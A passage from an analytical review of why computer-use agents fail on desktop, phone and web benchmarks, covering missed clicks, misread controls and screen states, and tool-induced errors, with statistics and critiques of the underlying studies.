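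Their follow-up experiment is more informative than the split. On 176 tasks, they compared the ordinary instruction, which states only the desired result, with a longer version that spells out the procedure. For example, one task asks for three named tracks in the audio editor Audacity. The longer version tells the agent to choose Tracks, then Add New, then Mono Track, and explains that the command for renaming a track is behind a small arrow beside its name. If agents failed mainly because they did not know where controls were or in what order to use them, these directions should have prevented many failures.

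The directions rescued almost none of the failed tasks. Full passes rose from 59.7% to 60.2%, which is one more success out of 176 tasks, and the average share of checks passed rose from 74.0% to 75.8%. The average time per task fell from 397 to 315 seconds, so the agent apparently used the directions to avoid searching. These results count against reading the 61.3% and 38.7% to mean that agents would succeed if they knew the procedure. They must still carry it out on the screen, which involves identifying the right element, hitting it, noticing whether the action worked and keeping track over many steps. The experiment does not separate these sources of difficulty, and the net gain of one task could hide a larger number of runs that changed from failure to success or from success to failure.

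### Vague requests on phones

The breakdown of phone failures differs from the desktop breakdowns partly because the instructions were different. The participants in *ElderBench* spoke as they would to a helper, and some described a difficulty without naming an action, such as "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it," from which an agent has to infer that it should turn up the volume. Zhan and colleagues found that AutoGLM sometimes treated such a remark as a question to answer. They place these runs in the largest category, intent and capability limits, which accounts for 36 of the 63 failures.

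That category includes agents that settled on a reading of a vague reference without enough evidence, and agents that kept searching for a function that the app, the permissions or the available actions didn't offer. Only the first group sounds like it acted on a confident misreading, so the 57.1% cannot be used to estimate how often that happened.

To measure how much the wording mattered, Zhan and colleagues rewrote 100 of the instructions as short, explicit commands and kept everything else the same. AutoGLM's successes rose from 37 to 61, a gain of 24 percentage points (95% confidence interval 14 to 34). Qwen3-VL-Flash, a general vision-language model, went from 23 to 46. Vague wording seems to be a large cause of failure on its own, but removing it doesn't account for the whole gain. AutoGLM also improved from 5 to 9 successes on the 18 instructions that were already clear, so either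 the rewriting added useful detail or some of the gain was luck.

Wording of this kind changes every other share in the row. Two of AutoGLM's 63 failures (3.2%) were in visual or action execution. If clearer requests had removed all 36 intent failures and nothing else had changed, those two would be 7.4% of the remaining 27. A benchmark with explicit instructions will tend to show a higher share of clicking errors than *ElderBench*, even if the agent clicks equally well on both.

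Two runs are also too few for a precise estimate, and which runs count as failures is slightly uncertain because an AI model judged them. When people checked its verdicts on AutoGLM, they disagreed with about 9 of the 130.

### Frontier agents on long tasks

Desktop agents have improved a great deal since the first version of OSWorld appeared in 2024. Xue and colleagues cite a score of 37% for Claude 3.7, from February 2025. By mid-2026, according to *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark. The OSWorld row in the table of breakdowns is based on GPT-5.4-mini, which solved only 18.3% of tasks, so its detailed shares describe the failures of an agent much weaker than the best ones of mid-2026.

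The best agents still failed most of the longer tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*. The table gives each model's best result within 500 steps, using the June 2026 release of the benchmark. A task counts as completed if it meets every requirement. The partial score gives credit for the checkpoints reached, and a task has about 27 checkpoints on average.

| Model | Tasks completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
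| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% |

Task length accounts for only part of the difficulty. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

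*OSWorld 2.0* concludes that these failures "are not about basic GUI control or coding". It attributes them to agents losing track of the overall task, even though they carry out individual actions well. Agents drop constraints the user stated, miss information that arrives while they work, guess when they could ask the user, and skip checks needed to complete the task. They struggle most when the task depends on information that is missing from the instruction and must be recovered from files, messages or earlier records. In one expense claim, the agent has to find an employee's details in a previous report.

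The partial scores give this conclusion some support, because an agent that could not operate software would be unlikely to reach half the checkpoints. *OSWorld 2.0* tags each task with the difficulties it contains, from a list of ten. Its researchers read the runs of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3 to see whether the agent had handled each difficulty, been blocked by it or never reached it. An early breakdown therefore doesn't count as a failure on difficulties that would have come later. The agents did worst with unstated information, large sets of items, conflicting sources and changing circumstances.

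However, the list of ten has no entry for finding a control or knowing what it does. If an agent misunderstood a button in the expense portal, this part of the analysis had no tag for that error. The list does include visual and spatial precision, which 45 of the 108 tasks require, and screens that keep changing, which matter in six tasks.

Another complication is that strong agents often avoid the graphical interface. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, programming interfaces and files, while Claude Opus 4.7 spent 37% on these and 37% on the graphical interface. An agent that edits a spreadsheet with a script cannot click the wrong cell. GPT-5.5 did worse when the requirements appeared only in the visible workflow, which suggests that avoiding the graphical interface hid some of its weakness in using it.

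The activity counts are consistent with this. When the researchers divided runs into five-step windows, the most common activity was locating things on the screen (15.5%), followed by working out what a tool does (13.8%). Carrying out actions accounted for 10.1%. *OSWorld 2.0* connects this pattern with failures of perception and of knowledge about the software. Its conclusion about basic control is therefore best read as a claim that frontier agents can usually click and type where they mean to, not that they know what they are clicking on.

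Being reliable at single actions also counts for less in a long task than one might expect. Suppose each action has an independent chance q of causing an error that the agent never repairs. The chance of completing a task of n actions is

(1 − q)ⁿ

When Claude Opus 4.7 issued one command at a time, it averaged 318 actions per task and completed 13.9% of tasks. If every action had the same independent chance q of being a fatal mistake, q would be about 0.6%, or one in roughly 160 actions. This is only an illustration, because real mistakes are not independent and tasks differ in length and difficulty. It shows that an agent can perform more than 99% of its actions acceptably and still fail six tasks in seven. The few actions that go wrong could be missed clicks, misread controls or bad decisions, and a general impression that the agent clicks competently is not enough to tell which.

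### Whether grounding is solved

Weaker models should make more aiming errors, so they are a good test of the claim that agents now click accurately enough. The claim holds up fairly well on the desktop and the phone. The agent of Xue and colleagues uses a model with eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems, and completed about 28% of its test tasks. Visual grounding errors caused 11.9% of its failures, even though that category includes misidentified controls as well as missed ones. For AutoGLM, which has nine billion parameters, visual or action execution errors accounted for 3.2% of failures. The two single-cause breakdowns from the previous section fall in the same range. *CUADebug* attributes 13.6% of failures to grounding and interaction, and the audit by Dong, Ma and colleagues attributes 13.9% to execution and grounding.

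GPT-5.4-mini's OSWorld result appears to conflict with these results, since about 34% of its failures included a grounding error. However, Choi and colleagues record every kind of mistake in a run, while the others record one cause. Missed clicks could easily occur in a third of failed runs and be the main cause in a tenth, because an agent can often see that a click did nothing and try again. GPT-5.4-mini failed to do this in one run, where it had to play a video stream in the media player VLC. It opened the correct dialog but missed the Play button, and it could have clicked again if it had not misjudged the state of the screen and assumed that the task was done.

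The web result is harder to reconcile with the claim. Grounding errors appeared in 35 of 50 WebForge tasks (70%), compared with 87 of 316 on OSWorld (28%). Both tests used the same model, judge and rules, so the labelling scheme alone cannot explain the difference. The WebForge sample is small, but its 95% confidence interval, roughly 56% to 81%, is far above the OSWorld figure. Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to dense pages with many small targets, which is plausible.

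The 70.0% estimate for missed clicks may be too high. The judge may count repeated clicks that have no effect, which can also result from a slow or broken page. It also relies on the agent's written account of its target. Sun and colleagues tested 27 AI models as judges of agent runs and found that the models relied more on the agent's narrative than on the screen. If an agent writes that it will click the search button but has mistaken another icon for it, a judge that relies on that statement will record a missed click, even though the agent misread the interface.

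It is also unclear how much agents would gain on these web tasks from clicking more accurately. GPT-5.4-mini completed one task in 50 whether it had no memory, full screenshots, or the cropped memory that had reduced grounding errors on OSWorld. When so few runs succeed, clicking could improve without raising the success rate, because another mistake could still end the run.

Earlier research gave grounding a larger role. Zhou and colleagues cite studies of web agents, beginning in 2023, in which researchers closed much of the performance gap by supplying the correct on-screen action. Their own results come from GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, but they still name visual grounding as one of two main limits on agents that work through the screen, along with long workflows. They base this judgement on reading failed runs, since their labels do not count missed clicks.

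The evidence therefore supports the claim only for desktop and phone tasks, where aiming errors are seldom the main reason for failure, even for small models. On dense web pages, they may be common for a small model such as GPT-5.4-mini. None of these breakdowns gives a separate figure for frontier models on the web. Sun and colleagues include web runs by Claude and Gemini agents, but their 86% figure combines all four platforms.

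## Clicks that miss the intended control

After an agent chooses a control, it has to work out the control's position on the screen. Missed clicks are seldom the main reason for failure on desktops and phones, but they matter for judging how decisively agents act, because an agent can be right about a control and still click the one beside it.

### From a control to coordinates

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OPENCUA*, released a family of agents with their training data, so it is easier to trace how an intention leads to a click in these agents than in a commercial system. An OpenCUA agent writes out its thoughts, then a one-sentence action, then a line of code. In one run, it had to install a browser extension. Its action sentence named the three-dot menu button in the top-right corner of Chrome, and its code gave the position as fractions of the screen's width and height, x = 0.988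 and y = 0.081. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, that is 1,897 pixels from the left and 87 from the top.

No separate program looks up the button. The model produces the digits as text, in the same way as it produces the sentence before them. A click works if the point falls anywhere inside the control:

x_min ≤ x ≤ x_max  and  y_min ≤ y ≤ y_max

In most tests of click accuracy, researchers draw a box around the target and count a predicted point as correct if it lies inside.

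OpenCUA learns where to click from training data that include 189,000 bounding boxes taken from accessibility trees and recordings of people at work. The researchers paired each recorded click with a frame from before the pointer began to move, because in a later frame the pointer would already be on the button and would reveal where to click.

To drag an item, the agent moves the pointer to the starting point, then issues a drag command that contains only the end point. Both points must be correct, so if each is correct with independent probability p, the drag succeeds with probability p². An agent that places 90% of its points correctly would therefore complete 81% of its drags.

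### Small and crowded targets

Kwak, Yoon and colleagues (2025) point out in *MEGA-GUI* that a target may cover less than 0.1% of a large screen. Many targets cover far less. For example, a toolbar icon 24 pixels square covers about 0.007% of a 4K display (3840 by 2160 pixels).

Some models also shrink the screenshot before they process it. Qwen2-VL and Kimi-VL-A3B, two of the models on which the OpenCUA agents are based, accept at most 829,440 pixels, a tenth of a 4K screenshot. Fitting that limit reduces the screenshot's width and height to about 32% of their original size and leaves the 24-pixel icon less than 8 pixels wide. The newer Qwen2.5-VL accepts more than 12 million pixels, so it can process the same screenshot without shrinking it. *OPENCUA* credits this higher limit with better results on ScreenSpot-Pro, the test that uses dense professional software.

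Even with the higher limit, the largest OpenCUA agent found 60.8% of the targets in ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 92.9% in ScreenSpot-V2, which uses a mix of phone, desktop and web screens. Professional software also has less familiar icons, so some of the gap may come from misread controls rather than poor aim.

An experiment by Kwak and colleagues partly separates the two. They started with UI-TARS-72B, a model trained to operate interfaces, and added three aids in turn. The table shows the gain from each in percentage points. OSWorld-G, the second test, uses ordinary desktop screens at 1920 by 1080.

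| Aid added | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G |
|---|---|---|
| Zooming in on a region about 1,000 pixels across | +28.5 | +2.2 |
| Enlarging that region threefold | +2.4 | +1.2 |
| Rewriting the instruction to describe the target | +5.2 | +9.6 |
| Final accuracy | 73.2% | 68.6% |

Zooming makes the target easier to find but adds no information about what the target does, so the 28.5-point gain suggests that small size and crowding caused many of the misses on dense screens. However, a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did the zooming and may have contributed its own knowledge of the software. Cropping also removes look-alike controls that the first model might have confused with the target.

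On ordinary screens, a better description of the control helped more than a closer view. But a description can also cause a miss. Given "Save the document", a model may click the floppy-disk icon. If the rewritten instruction specifies a button labelled "Save", the model may search for that word and fail to find it.

Clicking accurately is not enough for an agent to complete tasks. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored higher than the smaller OpenCUA-Qwen2-7B on both ScreenSpot-Pro (39.4% against 23.7%) and OSWorld-G (46.5% against 45.7%). But it completed 3.9% of the full tasks in OSWorld-Verified, while the OpenCUA agent completed 23.1%.

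### Progress by type of action

Still screenshots show whether a model can find a target, but not how well its clicks serve it in a live task. *OSWorld-Pro*, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues that labels every step of a run, comes closer. For each type of action, they report:

progress share = steps that advance a feasible subgoal / steps aimed at a feasible subgoal

The table gives this share for eight of their 14 models.

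| Model | Clicks | Drags and moves | Keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.5% | 74.3% | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.3% | 41.0% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 86.9% | 66.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.1% | 76.8% | 73.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 82.7% | 51.6% | 79.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 41.9% | 38.7% | 54.8% |
| MiniMax M3 | 39.0% | 24.2% | 78.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 29.6% | 11.3% | 41.4% |

MiniMax M3 made progress with 78.2% of its keyboard steps but only 39.0% of its clicks. This gap is the best sign here of a problem with aim, because an agent that didn't know what to do next should do badly with both. Wang and colleagues read its runs and found that it often missed in basic operations, such as clicking outside the x button when trying to close a window. Claude and GPT-5.6 models rarely made such errors. Qwen 3.5 122B made progress with an even smaller share of its clicks, but it also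 did poorly with the keyboard, so its result is weaker evidence of a problem with aim.

A step can fail to advance its subgoal for reasons other than a missed click. The agent may have chosen the wrong control and clicked it accurately, opened a menu to see its contents, or clicked the right button in a program that was slow to respond. Wang and colleagues do not count these cases separately. The labels used for the table also come from an LLM judge, which is much less reliable than people at deciding whether a step made progress.

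Repeatedly missing one control can make an agent's aim look worse than it is. If an agent hits nine controls at the first attempt and then clicks beside the tenth 14 times, only nine of its 23 clicks (39%) make progress, although it missed just one control in ten. Something like this may have happened to MiniMax M3, which spent an average of 64.3 steps on each feasible subgoal that it never completed, compared with 12.1 for Claude Opus 4.8.

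All 14 models did worse on drags and moves than on clicks. This may be because a drag requires placing two points instead of one, but the category also includes moving the pointer without clicking, which seldom counts as progress and may also explain the gap.

Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, the share for drags and moves rose from 41.0% to 74.3%, while the keyboard share rose only from 89.2% to 92.6%. Wang and colleagues think Anthropic probably trained the newer model specifically on pointer control. That's a reasonable guess, but Opus 4.8 may also have hovered less, which complicates the comparison.

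The pattern was different on AgentNetBench, the set of recorded screens released with OpenCUA. All seven models tested matched the recorded action more often when it depended on a position than when it involved typing or pressing keys. OpenCUA-32B matched 81.9% of the position-based actions and 66.1% of the keyboard actions. Part of the reason may be that the scoring accepts any point inside a box but requires the exact key combination for a shortcut. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that pointing is always harder than using the keyboard.

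### Selecting the "2" in H2O

Selecting text can require finer aim than clicking a button. In one task from *OPENCUA*'s error study, the agent must turn the 2 in "H2O" into a subscript. It has to press the mouse button between the H and the 2, drag to the gap between the 2 and the O, and apply the format, but it often selects extra characters.

Suppose an agent drags to select text whose letters are 8 pixels wide. A word processor usually moves each end of a selection to the nearest gap between letters, so the agent has about 4 pixels of leeway on either side. With coordinates written to three decimal places, as in the Chrome example, neighbouring horizontal positions on a 1920-pixel screen are 1.9 pixels apart, so only about four of the thousand possible values are right for each end of the drag.

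Training data offer little help with precise text selection. *OPENCUA* notes that examples of selecting single letters are hard to generate automatically. Accessibility trees, an easily obtained source of bounding boxes, usually treat a paragraph or a spreadsheet cell as one element. Drags of any kind are also rare, making up 2.3% of actions in the project's Ubuntu recordings, compared with 63.6% for clicks.

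The agent can select exactly one character without dragging. It could click anywhere in the word, move the cursor into place with the arrow keys, and hold Shift while pressing the right arrow once. An agent that keeps dragging has also chosen a poor method, so a labeller could reasonably attribute the failure to poor planning as well as poor aim.

Nothing in this example suggests that the agent misunderstood the request or the subscript command. Asking the user what the command does would not have corrected the selection. Checking the next screenshot could have helped, because the highlighting shows which characters the agent selected.

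A check works only if the agent can see the difference between the intended result and the actual one. *OPENCUA* reports that an agent may insert text one character away from the right place and then judge the result correct. The error study includes no count of such cases, so it does not show how often checks fail this way.

### A pop-up that moves

A booking task in *OSWorld 2.0* asks for the Deluxe Suite at Le Meurice, a hotel in Paris, on a mock site called TravelHub. A moving pop-up covers part of the search results, and the agent must close it before clicking on the hotel. The pop-up is at the upper right, the lower left and the middle right in three successive screenshots, so the agent's clicks keep missing the Close button.

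Let the button have width w and move sideways at speed v, and let t be the time between the screenshot and the click. A click aimed at the button's centre misses if

v · t > w / 2

Even a short delay can make an agent miss a moving button. In a hypothetical example, a button 30 pixels wide moves sideways at 20 pixels per second. A click aimed at the button's original centre will miss after three-quarters of a second. If the agent reasons for five seconds, the centre will have moved 100 pixels.

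The agent's coordinates were right for the screenshot it had. A test on still images would have counted the click as a hit, so benchmarks such as ScreenSpot-Pro cannot detect this kind of failure.

Methods that improve click accuracy on a still screen can reduce it when the screen is changing, because they take time. The unoptimised research version of MEGA-GUI takes an average of 21.5 seconds to locate a target.

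Checking the next screenshot helps only to a limited extent. The agent noticed a problem and wrote that "the popup keeps reappearing", which suggests it may have thought the pop-up had closed and come back, when it had never closed. Even a correct diagnosis would not have made the next click arrive sooner.

*OSWorld 2.0* concludes that extra reasoning cannot make up for the delay and that an agent would need to watch the screen continuously. That seems right for clicks that have to be aimed, but an agent might still get past the pop-up with a keyboard shortcut, or by opening the hotel's page directly if the site allowed it.

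Few tasks involve a constantly moving target. Smaller changes are more common, and *OPENCUA* lists network delays and differences between machines among the reasons an agent succeeds at a task in one run and fails in another. It does not report how many of these failures were missed clicks.

### A search that returns to the same wrong place

MEGA-GUI, the system built by Kwak and colleagues, doesn't operate software. It receives a still screenshot and an instruction, and returns a point. Gemini 2.5 Pro carries out the search:

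1. The model predicts where the target is, starting with the full screen.
2. If the point lies inside the current region, the system crops the region from the side farthest from that point.
3. If the point lies outside, the system widens the region to give the model more context. After a set number of such errors, it crops anyway.
4. The search ends when the region is small enough or when several predictions in a row fall close together.

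UI-TARS-72B then picks the final point on an enlarged copy of the region.

The third step is meant to correct a search that has gone wrong. Kwak and colleagues compared it with a version that could only zoom in, using 12 combinations of models and settings. Being able to zoom out raised accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro in all 12, by 1.1 to 4.4 percentage points.

On a screen crowded with similar elements, such as the layers panel of a design program, the model can focus on a conspicuous but wrong region and repeatedly return the same wrong coordinates. The system may then reach its error limit and stop before it recovers.

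Kwak and colleagues describe these wrong predictions as highly confident. Their published algorithm uses only the positions of the predictions, not probabilities, so "confident" may mean little more than that the predictions agree. The stopping rule counts such agreement as success. With a setting of three, for example, three neighbouring points can end the search even if they lie on the wrong layer.

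There is no count of how often the search gets stuck in the wrong region, but other figures put a rough limit on it. In the main configuration for ScreenSpot-Pro, the search appears to have kept the target inside the final region in about 90% of tasks. UI-TARS-72B then found the target in 81.4% of those, which gives the overall accuracy of 73%. A search stuck in the wrong region can therefore explain at most about ten of the 27 percentage points lost. The other 17 come from cases where UI-TARS-72B had the target in view and still chose the wrong point.

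Coordinates alone are not enough to tell whether the model identified the right layer but clicked in the wrong place, or mistook another layer for it. Either way, the instruction already specified the target, and an explanation of what layers do would not have helped much. A live agent that clicked the wrong layer could probably see it highlighted in the next screenshot. MEGA-GUI never gets a next screenshot, so we can only infer that checking would help in this case.

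### Checking where the click landed

An agent can look as decisive when it misses a control as when it misreads one, so a count of confident misreadings has to exclude cases where the agent read the control correctly but missed it.

Missed clicks also call for a different precaution, which is to check the next screenshot, since it usually shows where the click landed. Asking the user or reading the help pages would mostly repeat information the agent already has. If a window is still open after the agent tried to close it, the agent can aim again.

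Checking the screen after a click may be too late if the click deletes a file or sends a message. The agent could instead move the pointer first and take a screenshot before clicking. Many programs highlight the control under the pointer, so the screenshot could show which control the click would hit. This adds a step, and none of these studies measures how many misses it would prevent.

Agents that bundle several commands into one step cannot check each click, but this does not seem to have hurt the strongest models overall. In *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 completed about two more of the 108 tasks with bundling than without it, and Opus 4.7 completed about five more. Differences this small are weak evidence that bundling helps, but they suggest that checking the screen after every click may not be worth the extra steps for models that rarely miss.

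## Controls and screen states that agents misread

Agents misread interfaces in three ways: they mistake one control for another, misjudge what a control does, or misjudge the state of the screen.

A clearer label might stop an agent from confusing two controls, but it would not help an agent that misunderstands what a control does. Neither a label nor an explanation would help an agent that is wrong about the current setting.

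### Taking one control for another

Users reported many of the clearest cases. In *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched Reddit for product names combined with words such as "mistake" and "fault". They reviewed 1,850 posts and kept the 221 that described problems with computer-use agents. They then interviewed 14 people who had used such agents, for 30 to 40 minutes each, and based their questions on the problems in the posts.

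One interviewee explicitly asked an agent to open Microsoft's Edge browser, but it repeatedly opened the workplace app Feishu. Zhang and colleagues attribute the error to the visual similarity of the two programs.

Another interviewee tried an agent on a car's settings screen, which had icons and no text. The agent did not recognise the symbol for a heated seat, and it could not tell the driver's seat from the passenger's. The same person saw an agent struggle to find the "user agreement" checkbox on a music app's login page, where the box had no text beside it.

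Other reports are harder to classify. In a Google spreadsheet, an agent kept selecting the wrong column, often one next to the column it needed. Neighbouring columns look alike, so the agent may have confused them, or it may have aimed at the right column and missed. Choi and colleagues illustrate a similar error, in which an agent clicked the thumbnail of the third page when it should have been working on the second.

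In one flight booking, the user wanted the 19th and the 26th, but the agent selected the 18th and the 27th. A constant error in where it clicked would normally have shifted both dates in the same direction, so the agent more likely misread the calendar or made two separate slips.

Some errors seem to come from the software between the model and the screen. One user reported that when an agent announced a click at (637, 20), the pointer went to (1274, 40). Both coordinates had exactly doubled, which suggests that this software scaled them wrongly. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, also attribute some mix-ups between controls to this software. In one open-source agent they examined, the component that matches a description to a place on the screen confused taskbar icons with browser launchers.

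The user study shows that people encounter these errors, but not how often, because the researchers selected posts about problems and the interviewees described theirs from memory. It also includes no trajectories, so readers can't tell whether an agent hovered over the icon first or wrote that it was unsure. One interviewee lost all the footage from a long screen recording because an agent wrongly clicked to stop it. It's unclear from the account whether the agent misread the button or hit it by accident.

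### Misjudging what a control does

An agent can also find the right control, read its label correctly and still misunderstand what it does. Other mistakes usually hide this one, because an agent that gets lost in the menus may never reach the control it would have misunderstood. In *From Imperative to Declarative*, Wang, Li and Chen (2026) removed many of those other mistakes by having ordinary code do most of the navigating and clicking.

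To give every slide in a PowerPoint presentation a blue background, an agent normally has to click Design, Format Background, Solid fill, Fill Color, Blue and Apply to All. With a research system called the Declarative Model Interface (DMI), the model has to output only "Blue" and "Apply to All", and DMI's code determines the sequence of clicks and carries it out. DMI also has commands for operations that otherwise need careful mouse movements, such as moving a scroll bar to 80% or selecting a range of lines.

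DMI needs a map of each program's controls. Before any task begins, a crawler clicks through the program and compares the accessibility tree before and after each click to record which controls reveal which others. The maps for Word, Excel and PowerPoint each contain more than 4,000 controls, and each took less than three hours of automatic exploration and about a day and a half of human work. The model receives a shortened text version with 1,000 to 2,000 controls.

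The map has to record the route to each control as well as its name, because the same control can do different things depending on how the agent reached it. In Word, Font Color, Outline Color and Underline Color each open a colour palette, and the same blue square changes a different property in each case. An agent that looked only at the palette could identify the square without knowing which property it would change.

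Wang, Li and Chen tested DMI with OpenAI's GPT-5 on 27 Office tasks from the Windows version of OSWorld, running each task three times. They compared it with UFO-2, Microsoft's agent framework, restricted to the graphical interface. UFO-2 succeeded in 44.4% of runs. Adding DMI raised the success rate to 74.1% and cut the average number of model calls in successful runs from 8.16 to 4.61.

Misread control functions accounted for 28.6% of the remaining failures. That percentage represents only six runs. There were 81 runs in all, and a success rate of 74.1% leaves 21 failures, which fits every published share:

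| Cause of failure with DMI | Share | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous task description | 42.9% | 9 |
| Misread control function | 28.6% | 6 |
| Weak understanding of what is on the screen | 14.3% | 3 |
| Misunderstood detail of the task | 9.5% | 2 |
| Error in the map of controls | 4.8% | 1 |

If the 21 failures were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 28.6% (six failures) would be about 14% to 50%. They probably weren't independent, because each task was run three times and the same misunderstanding could recur. Two tasks that failed in all three runs could account for all six failures, and the paper gives exactly two examples.

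The subscript option in Word's Find and Replace dialog applies to the whole replacement field, even if the user has selected only part of it. If an agent types "H2O" as the replacement text, selects the 2 and turns on subscript, Word will lower all three characters. In the earlier H2O task, the agent failed because it could not select a single character, but here selecting only the 2 would not help.

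The other example is conditional formatting in Excel, which changes a cell's appearance according to a rule. The rule applies to every cell in the selected region, including blank ones, so an agent that formats a range with gaps may colour empty cells by mistake. Both labels are accurate but don't show how much of the document the command will affect.

Wang, Li and Chen recommend that developers put fuller descriptions in the accessibility data that agents read. For example, the description of Excel's Name Box should explain that users must press Enter to confirm an entry. Fixed descriptions would not cover every case, since some controls change with context. Typing certain text into a field in Word's Find and Replace dialog changes the "Next" button to "Go To".

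#### What the baseline can tell us

Without DMI, the agent failed in 45 runs. Fourteen of these were errors in finding or reaching a control, and seven involved complex interactions such as dragging. Another six were in a category that covers both misunderstood tasks and misread control functions, and the other 18 overlapped with the categories used for DMI. Misread functions have no separate count, so they could account for anywhere from zero to 24 of the failures.

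The experiment suggests that agents still misread what controls do when they no longer have to find their way through the menus. It does not show that DMI made the model worse at understanding controls, because six misread functions would be 13% of 45 failures but 29% of 21 even if the model's understanding had not changed.

In another test, the researchers gave the agent the map as text, but it still had to do its own clicking. GPT-5 succeeded in 42.0% of runs with the map and 44.4% without it, so knowing the names and locations of controls made no clear difference. Zhou and colleagues found a similar result when they gave GPT-5.4 written directions. With the map, the smaller GPT-5-mini improved from 17.3% to 23.5%, a gain of about five runs out of 81, which is weak evidence that it had lacked some knowledge of the controls.

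The map doesn't test whether a good explanation of a control would prevent misunderstandings. Its descriptions come from the programs themselves, so they may leave out the detail that the agent gets wrong, such as the scope of the subscript option.

The six failures also can't be counted as decisive wrong actions. Wang, Li and Chen assigned causes from each run's results and the model's own summary of its reasoning. They don't report whether the agent expressed doubt before it used the control, or how well labellers agreed on the cause.

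### Misjudging the state of the screen

An agent may know what a control does and still misuse it because it is wrong about what has already happened. One example is the *CUADebug* run where the agent believed it had already selected the right chart type. Choi and colleagues give their judge a similar example, in which the agent writes that an image is selected when the screenshot shows a selected text box. If the agent then pressed Delete, it would remove the text box instead of the image.

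A missed click can lead to this kind of error. In the VLC task described earlier, the agent missed the Play button and then treated the task as finished. When Choi and colleagues added their error detector, the agent pressed Ctrl+N to reopen the dialog and completed the task.

#### When the tools give the agent a false picture

An agent can also get the screen wrong because the tools that take screenshots, carry out actions and report the results give it wrong or outdated information. Shao and colleagues studied such failures in 40 open-source agents. From about 2,000 bug reports, they confirmed 99 failures, either from the developers' fixes or by reproducing the problem. They then looked for the same mistakes in the other agents, and those they could reproduce brought the total to 335.

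One agent could not choose an option from a dropdown list because taking a screenshot closed the list. The agent kept reopening the list and taking another screenshot, which closed it again, in an endless loop. Another agent's tool reported that a key press had succeeded before the computer had finished redrawing the screen, so the next screenshot still showed the old state. An agent that relied on that screenshot might repeat an action that had already worked.

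A third agent, UI-TARS-desktop, had to send a WhatsApp message. It typed the text, identified the Send button and clicked in the right place, but its own transparent status window covered the button and received the click, so the message was not sent. A labeller who saw only the screenshots could easily record a missed click, and might also record a misread screen if the agent then reported that it had sent the message.

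By this count, 88 of the 335 failures (26.3%) arose while tools were capturing or interpreting the screen, and another 61 (18.2%) while they were reporting the effects of an action or keeping track of windows and sessions. These figures don't measure what fraction of all misreadings comes from tools, because Shao and colleagues set out to collect tool failures. They also searched for known mistakes in other agents, which gives more weight to bugs that many projects share. The study covers only open-source software, and the companies behind commercial agents may have fixed some of these problems.

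In 119 cases, the agent behaved wrongly and the software gave no signal that would have stopped it, such as a crash or an error message. This count is based on the software's warnings, so it doesn't show how often the agent acted wrongly without expressing doubt. The warnings and the doubts are related, though, because an agent has less reason to write that it is unsure when a tool reports that an action has succeeded.

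### What happened when an agent saw more screenshots

If agents misread the screen because they lack context, showing them similar screens from earlier runs should help. In the OSWorld memory experiment described earlier, Choi and colleagues also tested cropped screenshots without their full system's subtask matching and error detector. The table compares this version with the others, in percentages of all 316 tasks.

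| Memory | Success | Cognitive | Visual state | Hidden operation | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 | 82.6 | 73.1 | 67.1 | 27.5 |
| Full screenshots | 20.4 | 75.0 | 69.6 | 78.8 | 36.1 |
| Crops only | 25.8 | 72.4 | 68.3 | 60.3 | 32.1 |
| Complete system | 27.2 | 67.1 | 32.3 | 52.5 | 22.5 |

With full screenshots, the share of tasks with misread screen states fell from 73.1% to 69.6%, while grounding errors became more common. This suggests that the two kinds of error don't come from a single weakness in vision. Choi and colleagues conclude that the extra pictures helped the agent work out where it was, but made it harder to find and hit the right control.

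The evidence for the first half of that explanation is weak. The fall of 3.5 percentage points is about 11 tasks, and the agent also succeeded on about seven more tasks, which could no longer receive an error label. Among failed tasks, the share with a misread state fell only from about 89% to 87%. If we treat the two sets of runs as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the overall change is from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 4. The evidence for an increase in grounding errors is stronger, with an interval of roughly 1 to 16 points.

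Even that increase does not necessarily mean that the agent's aim got worse. Under the judge's strict rule for grounding, an agent that chooses the right control more often also has more chances to miss it. In the "dissolve" transition task, for example, the agent with full screenshots identified the correct sidebar icon instead of guessing at a menu entry, but clicked too far to the left. It still made a mistake, but it had come closer to completing the task.

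Progress through a task can't fully explain the additional missed clicks, because the complete system succeeded more often than either of the other versions with memory, yet had the fewest grounding errors. The clutter of full screenshots therefore probably did some harm.

The last two rows give stronger evidence that the causes are separate. Misread states fell from 68.3% to 32.3% of tasks (about 114 fewer tasks), but success rose by only 1.4 percentage points (about four tasks). If misread states had been the only problem in most of those runs, many more should have succeeded. The agent usually seems to have had other problems too, such as not finding a menu or misunderstanding the task.

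The experiment doesn't show which part of the complete system reduced the misreadings. Choi and colleagues credit the closer match between memories and subtasks, but they added the error detector at the same time. The detector can block a proposed action, so it could have caught many misreadings before the agent acted on them.

Old screenshots can also mislead an agent directly. The judge's instructions include a fifth kind of failure, in which the agent follows a memory from another task. In their example, an agent working in LibreOffice repeatedly opens the code editor Visual Studio Code because it retrieved a memory from that program. The published breakdown has no figure for this error, so some runs in the table may have failed for a reason it doesn't show.

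### Tests with misleading labels and instructions

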